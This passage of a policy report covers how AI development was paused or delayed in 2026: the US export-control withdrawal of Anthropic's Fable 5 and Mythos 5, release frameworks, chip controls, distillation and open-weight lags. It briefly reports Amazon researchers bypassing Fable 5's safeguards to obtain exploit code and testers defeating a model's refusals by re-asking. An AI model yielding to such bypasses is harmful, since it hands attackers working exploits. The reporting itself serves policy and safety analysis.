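| Anthropic's 14-day wait, for each new model | 4 to 6 days | 0.2 to 0.3 |

At the faster pace METR estimated for Anthropic alone, six weeks would correspond to about 3.3 points, still too few to show up clearly in one model's score.

These cases show that a leading developer can stop important training for weeks and survive commercially. OpenAI did so twice in three months and still launched GPT-6 Astra between the two stops. It is unclear whether the pauses delayed any capability jump, because nobody knows when the models would have been ready without them. OpenAI has not published its pre-July schedule. Anthropic has given more useful information, the old and new dates for the start of pretraining, but outsiders have no independent evidence for the old date.

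The effect on the frontier as a whole is smaller still. Less than six weeks after OpenAI's September halt ended, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored about five months ahead of Epoch's trend line. OpenAI's customers and researchers may have waited for the company's next model, but anyone willing to switch companies did not have to wait.

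## Cases in which governments held models back or tried to

When governments have delayed AI models, they have nearly always delayed their release, often only within their own borders. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department went further with an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from customers worldwide and also restricted the company's own staff.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. That Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the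 letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said it had 90 minutes to comply.

The warning came from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed.

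The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available, and Dragos and Cisco kept the earlier Mythos Preview, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. The order kept the model from some defenders as well as from possible attackers. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had invited to join its partner programme, lost its promised access.

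### The legal power behind it

Export controls normally apply to goods, software and technical information that leave the country. They also cover "deemed exports". Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. This is why the order applied to people living in the US and to Anthropic's own employees.

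Commerce acted through an "is-informed letter", a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain transactions. Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

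Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Commerce gave. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

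Both grounds are open to challenge. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought Commerce lacked it. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, so it is a strange basis for a rule that covers people from other countries, such as Canada and Germany.

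No court ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order vacated (The Next Web, 2026) but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another developer just as quickly, and that developer would not know whether it could win in court.

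### Internal use during the withdrawal

From 12 June, Anthropic's foreign employees could not use either model without a licence. The reported terms did not stop American employees from using the models or the company from training new ones. Anthropic has not said publicly how much its American staff used the models during the withdrawal. On 26 June a second letter exempted the foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, so they were without the underlying model for two weeks.

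This may have slowed Anthropic's research slightly. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions estimates that between 30% and 70% of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. If half of its researchers are, and the new model makes its users 1.8 times as fast, as Fable 5 did in METR's pilot, then withholding it from them would reduce the company's total research labour by 22%. Over 14 days, the loss would be about three days of work, or a day and a half under Cotra's formula, in which research also depends on compute. The real loss was probably smaller, because METR compared Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.6, and the foreign staff could still use the newer Opus 4.8.

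### How the controls ended

The letter of 26 June also allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". It left the controls on Fable 5 in place, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Six days earlier, according to the forum post, bettors on a prediction market had put the chance that American customers would have Fable 5 back by 1 July at only about 30%.

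During those 19 days Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to catch Amazon's technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is right, the withdrawal closed a gap in the safeguards without keeping any new hacking ability from attackers, at least judging by Amazon's report.

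The government may have wanted time to strengthen its own national security systems. An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until it had done so, perhaps within a few weeks. But the known conditions for lifting the controls concern Anthropic's behaviour. According to DW, the company agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

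Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. These promises may affect release dates for longer than the order did, because they apply to future models.

### GPT-5.6 and the 30-day access framework

On 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman said the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day but limited access at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, so the request delayed general release by around twelve days. The request did not require OpenAI to stop training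 the model or using it internally.

The request came while the administration was designing a more permanent arrangement under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold. A developer can then volunteer to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose.

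An earlier draft, from May, allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). At the frontier's recent pace, a 30-day wait would delay outsiders' access to 1.2 to 1.6 ECI points of progress, but not the company's own access.

Early government access might not delay release. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before its partners got it, and a 30-day government test would fit inside that period if it started early enough. The delay would be longest if a developer gave the government the model only when it was otherwise ready for release. The public could still wait more than 30 days, because the order sets no limit on how long a model stays with trusted partners before general release.

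The threshold is based on hacking ability, so it also might not cover a model that is unusually good at AI research but ordinary at hacking. Such a model would do more than most to speed up the development of its successor.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The executive order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. Commerce forced one company to withdraw its models after the company refused a request to pause. Two weeks later, the company's main rival accepted a similar request and waited for permission to launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion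 as Conner on the day GPT-5.6 appeared.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

A separate Just Security essay on the executive order argued that the courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that no statute authorized. The courts can protect companies this way only if one of them sues. A lawsuit can last longer than a model stays at the frontier, and a developer that wins may still need the same officials' goodwill for its next release. Anthropic complied and negotiated, although it thought the government had misunderstood the risk.

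Conner is right about GPT-5.6, because OpenAI waited for permission that no law required. But a normal licensing system has published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal, and companies have none of these here. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact. It also suggests that the order may have had more to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude than with the model. Conner shares the worry about political abuse but accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Outsiders cannot tell whether the order was legitimate because of the secrecy around it.

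Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Members of Congress have proposed several such processes, but none had become law by early December.

### The White House accord of 29 September

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord's name uses the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence".

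*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks that the accord calls for. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure models do not break into outside systems. An internal team should confirm that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor should also assess them. An independent board committee should oversee these checks and make sure the company fixes any problems.

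The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several of the practices were already in place at the companies that signed. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

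The accord does not change when a model is trained, used internally or released. When Brockman signed it, OpenAI was nine days into its September halt. An outside auditor of the kind the accord recommends could have checked whether OpenAI had fixed its security before restarting, but the accord gives auditors no power to prolong a halt. The checks during training could still help regulators enforce a later law, because a condition on training is unenforceable if nobody monitors the training.

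### Antitrust law and joint slowdowns

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. If they used those meetings to agree on when to train or release their next models, they could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they sell. Violations carry fines of up to $100 million for companies and up to ten years in prison for executives, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

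Governments have applied antitrust law to agreements about the pace of technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed to delay developing and installing pollution controls. They settled that year without admitting wrongdoing and accepted a ban on such agreements. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

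Those carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, whereas AI companies would be holding back one they consider dangerous. US courts may give that difference little weight. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court said it was up to Congress to decide whether competition was bad for safety.

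A company can slow down alone without this risk, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. It can also follow a rival's example, as long as the two have not agreed to do so. Publicly offering to stop if rivals stop is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat such an offer as an invitation to collude. Agreeing on methods for testing models is safer than agreeing on dates, since courts usually weigh the benefits of common standards against any harm to competition.

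A promise from the Justice Department not to sue would help only partly, because it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. A stronger waiver needs a basis in statute. In 2020 the federal government used the Defense Production Act to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment, with protection from antitrust suits. Congress could write a similar exemption for AI safety. It could also impose the same delay on every developer, so that the companies would not need an agreement.

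### Delayed launches in Europe

European regulators have delayed AI products mainly through data-protection law. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It said OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and brought it back on 28 April, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. Italians lost access for four weeks, but OpenAI's staff and users elsewhere could still use GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the order.

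Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard by about a month in 2023 after Ireland's data-protection regulator asked for more information. Bard launched there in July, almost four months after it became available in the US. Anthropic opened its Claude app to Europeans in May 2024, ten months after opening it to Americans and Britons. No regulator ordered that delay, so it is harder to say how much of it was due to regulation.

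Ireland's regulator also delayed some of Meta's training. In June 2024, at the regulator's request, Meta postponed plans to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and it did not begin until the following spring. While it waited, Meta still trained and released Llama 3.1 and the first models of a new generation, Llama 4.

Open-weight models are harder to keep out of a country. In January 2025 the Italian authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. People in Italy could still download the model's weights and run them.

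The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP of training compute, so the Commission may learn about a powerful model before its training ends. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to restrict a model in the EU or order its withdrawal. These powers apply only to the EU market, so they would not stop a developer in California from using the model for research.

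### Registration before release in China

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public generative AI that could influence public opinion. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after receiving approval. Ordinary testing probably accounted for some of the five-month delay.

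The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that China has turned registration into a licence, giving the government a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what those products may say. Much of the assessment does concern political content and other unlawful material. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions on 31 types of risk, from undermining state power to discrimination. The models should give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time, but a model that does so could still be dangerously good at hacking.

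The rules exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model and use it for research while waiting for approval. The rules have lasted more than three years, much longer than any of the American interventions, but they delay only public release in China.

### Talks between governments

The United States and China have started to discuss AI but have not announced any agreement to delay it. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account stressed keeping AI under human control, Catherine Thorbecke reports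 in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

On 30 November, British prime minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The independent checks could become a condition for training or releasing models, but the announced plan sets no limit on either.

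### Speed, legal footing and staying power

| Action | What it delayed | Length of delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Anthropic's models, 2026 | Customers' access, and internal use by foreign staff | 19 days for Fable 5 customers, 14 days for staff | Export controls, on untested grounds |
| US request on GPT-5.6, 2026 | General release | About 12 days | Voluntary |
| US access framework, 2026 | Release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days, possibly none | Voluntary |
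| White House accord, 2026 | Nothing | None | Voluntary |
| Italy's order on ChatGPT, 2023 | Access in Italy | 4 weeks | Data-protection law |
| Irish inquiry into Bard, 2023 | Release in the EU | About a month | Data-protection law |
| Irish request to Meta, 2024 | Training on Europeans' posts | About 11 months | Data-protection law |
| China's registration rules, since 2023 | Public release in China | Up to 5 months for Ernie Bot | Binding regulation |

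A government can withdraw a model within hours if the model runs on the developer's own servers. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* suggests that access to a cloud service may be harder to regulate than software that people download. The June order supports this only for partial restrictions, because Anthropic could not quickly separate Americans from foreigners but could easily shut everyone out. Shutting everyone out would have been impossible with an open-weight model.

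A government that wants a longer delay would find it easier to act before a model's release, as China does, than to keep a released model withdrawn. According to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, so the government faced pressure from the first day to restore it. A model that nobody outside the company has used has no customers to complain about its absence.

None of these actions stopped a frontier training run, and only the June order is known to have restricted a developer's internal use of its best model. It did so because the deemed-export rule depends on who uses a technology, not on whether customers also have it. On Commerce's reading of the law, the department could send the same kind of letter about a model a company has not released. That could keep much of the company's research staff from using the model, with only a few hours' notice and no new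 legislation.

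## Chip limits and the gap between leaders and followers

The government actions of 2026 mostly applied to models that companies had already trained. American export controls on chips, which began in October 2022, act much earlier by denying Chinese developers some of the hardware they need to train models. These controls are the nearest thing to a natural experiment in delaying capability by limiting an input, though a messy one, because the US government kept changing the limits and Chinese companies found several ways around them.

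### What the United States restricted

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both calculation speed and the speed of connections between chips. It also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. The limits covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, the main chips for training frontier models at the time. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which did AI calculations about as fast but had slower connections.

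Commerce closed this loophole in October 2023 by dropping the connection limit. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about a seventh of the H100's calculation speed but more memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its own memory), which largely determines how fast a chip generates text. The H20 was therefore poor for pretraining but good for running models, including to generate the huge number of practice answers that reinforcement learning requires. Commerce had aimed its limits at pretraining, and developers shifted much of their effort away from pretraining shortly afterward.

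The US restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before then, a Chinese company could usually rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy.

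China has far less computing power than the United States. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

### How Chinese companies adapted

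Chinese companies bought chips while they could. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth from Nvidia. After the October rule, Tencent said it had enough for at least a couple more generations of its main model. Stockpiles like these can delay the effect of a control by years.

Smugglers supplied more chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Some companies rented chips in foreign data centres.

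Developers also learned to train models with less hardware. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which saves most of the calculation. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at low precision and wrote software that moved data between chips while they were calculating, which made up for much of the H800's slower data transfer.

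Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a tenth of its estimate for GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25, which it labels speculative). Kimi K2.5 still scored 148 on the ECI, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. Some of Kimi K2.5's efficiency came from good engineering, but a follower can also learn from the leader's model.

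### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the original technique, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Companies with closed models rarely reveal those probabilities, so a rival must use the teacher's text output instead. The rival sends the teacher many questions, keeps the answers that pass some check, and trains its own model to write similar ones. This avoids much of the trial and error that produced the teacher's abilities.

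DeepSeek demonstrated this by distilling its reasoning model, R1, into several smaller open-weight models. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a difficult maths contest. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. The technique clearly works, but much smaller models perform far worse than the original.

Distillation doesn't take much data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models tend to do best on the benchmarks their developers had in mind,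 and a developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

Distillation weakens chip controls because a developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's compute. An American company that sells access to its best model therefore passes on part of what the controls withhold. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) made this point two days before the November rule took effect. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were blocking suspected distillation more aggressively. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), those blocks and the new rule were together delaying Chinese flagship models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

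### Measuring the gap

Most estimates of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Meta and Amazon have published strong ones too.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured each day's gap from the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It repeated each comparison many times with resampled benchmark results, and counted the closed model as not significantly better if the open model won at least 5% of the time.

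That test is generous because a model that loses nine times out of ten still counts as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher central score, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap of 8 points supports the longer figure, since the frontier gains 14 to 15.5 points a year and would take six to seven months to gain 8.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and measured the gap from the first day a public closed model matched the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. An estimate made just after a major open release will therefore make the followers look closer than an average over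 several months would.

In cybersecurity the gap is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, uses a version of the ECI made up of hacking tests. The best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. That put it between GPT-5.4 (released in March, 157 points) and GPT-5.5 (released in April, 162 points), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

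Government testers got similar results with the previous model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was level with a four-month-old model at hacking and a six-month-old one overall.

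| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| GLM-5.3 on hacking tests, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 on hacking tests, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 overall, June 2026 (CAISI) | 6 months |

The true gap is probably at or above the upper end of these estimates, because open-weight models do worse on tests their developers could not see in advance. On a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, the scores were 42% and 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

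All these estimates also measure the gap from a closed model's release. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February, and by mid-October no open-weight model had matched its score of 165 on Epoch's hacking index. Measured from the start of internal use, that lead was already almost eight months.

### Did the controls buy time?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. To measure how much of that lag is due to export controls, we would need to know how far behind Chinese developers would be without them. There is no comparison group of Chinese developers exempt from the controls, and Epoch's data begin after the first controls, so a before-and-after comparison isn't possible with them either.

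Looking for changes in the gap after each new rule doesn't help much, because stockpiles spread the effect over years and single releases move the gap more than any rule seems to. DeepSeek's V3 was nearly ten months behind in December 2024, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Less than a month later the company released R1, which was 130 days behind by Raschka's count. The gap also partly measures how fast followers can copy leaders, which depends only loosely on how many chips they have.

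One reading of this record is that the controls achieved little. After four years of restrictions, Chinese companies still reproduce most American advances within a year, often with a tenth of the compute. The controls also gave them a strong reason to train efficiently and to support Chinese chipmakers.

The other reading is that the gap would be months shorter without the controls. Companies that can do so much with a tenth of the compute might match the leaders if they had as much. Chinese developers describe chips as the constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed its next reasoning model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Tang Jie, who helped found Z.ai, has said that the gap with the United States may be widening.

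By a rough calculation, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about seven months behind. This assumes, as in the frontier estimates given earlier, that training compute grows 4.1× a year and that better algorithms and data make it 10× more effective each year, so effective compute grows 41× a year. If algorithms and data instead brought a yearly gain of 50× or 2×, the lag would be five or 13 months. The average Chinese lag is also seven months, so the shortage of compute is large enough to explain all of it.

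But the controls did not cause the whole shortage. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, while Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing costs at almost $10 billion for a single quarter of 2026. Z.ai could not have matched that spending in an open market, although Alibaba or ByteDance might have come closer. If Chinese developers would have had a third of the leaders' compute without controls, instead of a tenth, the middle estimate implies a lag of three and a half months, so the controls would account for nearly four months of the current lag. Nobody knows whether a third is the right figure. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by some months, and there is little sign of a delay of years.

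The November rule may have a larger effect, because it reaches the rented chips that many companies relied on. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress at half its old speed and fall another six months behind the frontier every year. If it instead kept improving at its old speed but released bigger updates less often, the setback would be much milder, with its newest model averaging six months old instead of three.

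Even a clear slowdown in 2027 would be hard to attribute to the rule alone. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that Chinese developers face both the rule and American companies' clampdown on distillation at the same time.

### If only the leaders slow down

If the leading American companies stopped improving their models for 90 days while everyone else kept improving at 14 ECI points a year, a gap of 8 points would shrink to about 4.5. How long the gap would take to close completely depends on modelling assumptions, especially how much of the followers' progress comes from the leaders.

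Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. This is plausible, but the effect would take time, because copying is slow even when the leader's results are public. A small academic team needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Epoch AI points out that a company that understood a rival's new method immediately would still need perhaps three months for a training run. Followers would therefore lose very little in the first months of a pause, when they would still be busy with what the leaders had already released, and would run short of things to copy only if the pause lasted longer.

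Delaying release, unlike delaying training, increases the leader's real advantage, because the leader keeps using its new model for research while followers have nothing new to distil. The objection that slowing down would hand China the lead therefore applies much more to delays in training than to delays in release. Leaders would also keep their chips during any pause. If models take over more of AI research, a company with the chips to run more of them will pull further ahead once it restarts.

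The delays of 2026 were too short to test much of this, though OpenAI's may have made the gap look smaller. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is measured from 1 September, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 became the first model to match its score. GPT-6 Astra, which is slightly stronger than Fable 5.1 on the ECI, came out around ten days later, after OpenAI's August pause. If OpenAI would otherwise have released Astra in August, the pause made Kimi look a few weeks closer to the frontier without improving Kimi itself.

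Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview kept followers from training on the outputs of a model that was unusually good at hacking. Six months later, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, still scored 5 points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's hacking index. But it also scored 2 points below GPT-5.5, which anyone could pay to use, so the restriction may not be the reason for the gap.

### Open weights and the end of control over timing

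A company can switch off a closed model, monitor its users, ban some of them and improve the safeguards. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, as AISI notes, because anyone can then run the model on a private machine and remove the safeguards. The safeguards may also be weak to begin with. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by asking again. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved writing exploits.

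In October Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. *Open-weight models* reports that the model worked out the underlying flaws from those fixes and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. This is easier than finding unknown flaws, which Mythos Preview could do in the spring. Still, about six months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, anyone could download a model with a skill close to the one that led to the restriction.

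The followers' lag limits how much time a leader can gain by withholding a closed model. If an open-weight model will have the same ability in six months, defenders have about six months to prepare, even if the leader never releases its own model.

Tighter chip controls on China could lengthen this period, but only up to a point, because American companies publish weights too. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, so without Chinese models the open-weight gap would have been about six months instead of three. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict what its own companies publish before the weights came out, because chip limits do little to stop people from running a model they have already downloaded. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched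 the frontier's performance within a year.

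## Proposed rules and how each would delay a jump

Chip controls limit who can buy hardware. In the second half of 2026, American lawmakers, companies and researchers also proposed rules on what developers may do with the chips and models they already have. None had become law by 9 December.

The policy writer Anton Leicht distinguishes three kinds of pacing in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, chiefly compute. Safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they go further. Speed limits cap how much progress developers can make at a time. Leicht thinks a lasting policy would need all three, one after another.

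In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed four options, which were a temporary pause on improving capability, a fixed division of compute, a research lag, and a ceiling on risk. They see the pause as a stopgap that needs little preparation, and the risk ceiling as the best rule if a government can run it competently. Between those two, they recommend either the fixed division of compute or the research lag, but not both.

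### Where the bills stand

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. A new Congress begins on 3 January, and any bill that has not passed by then would have to be reintroduced.

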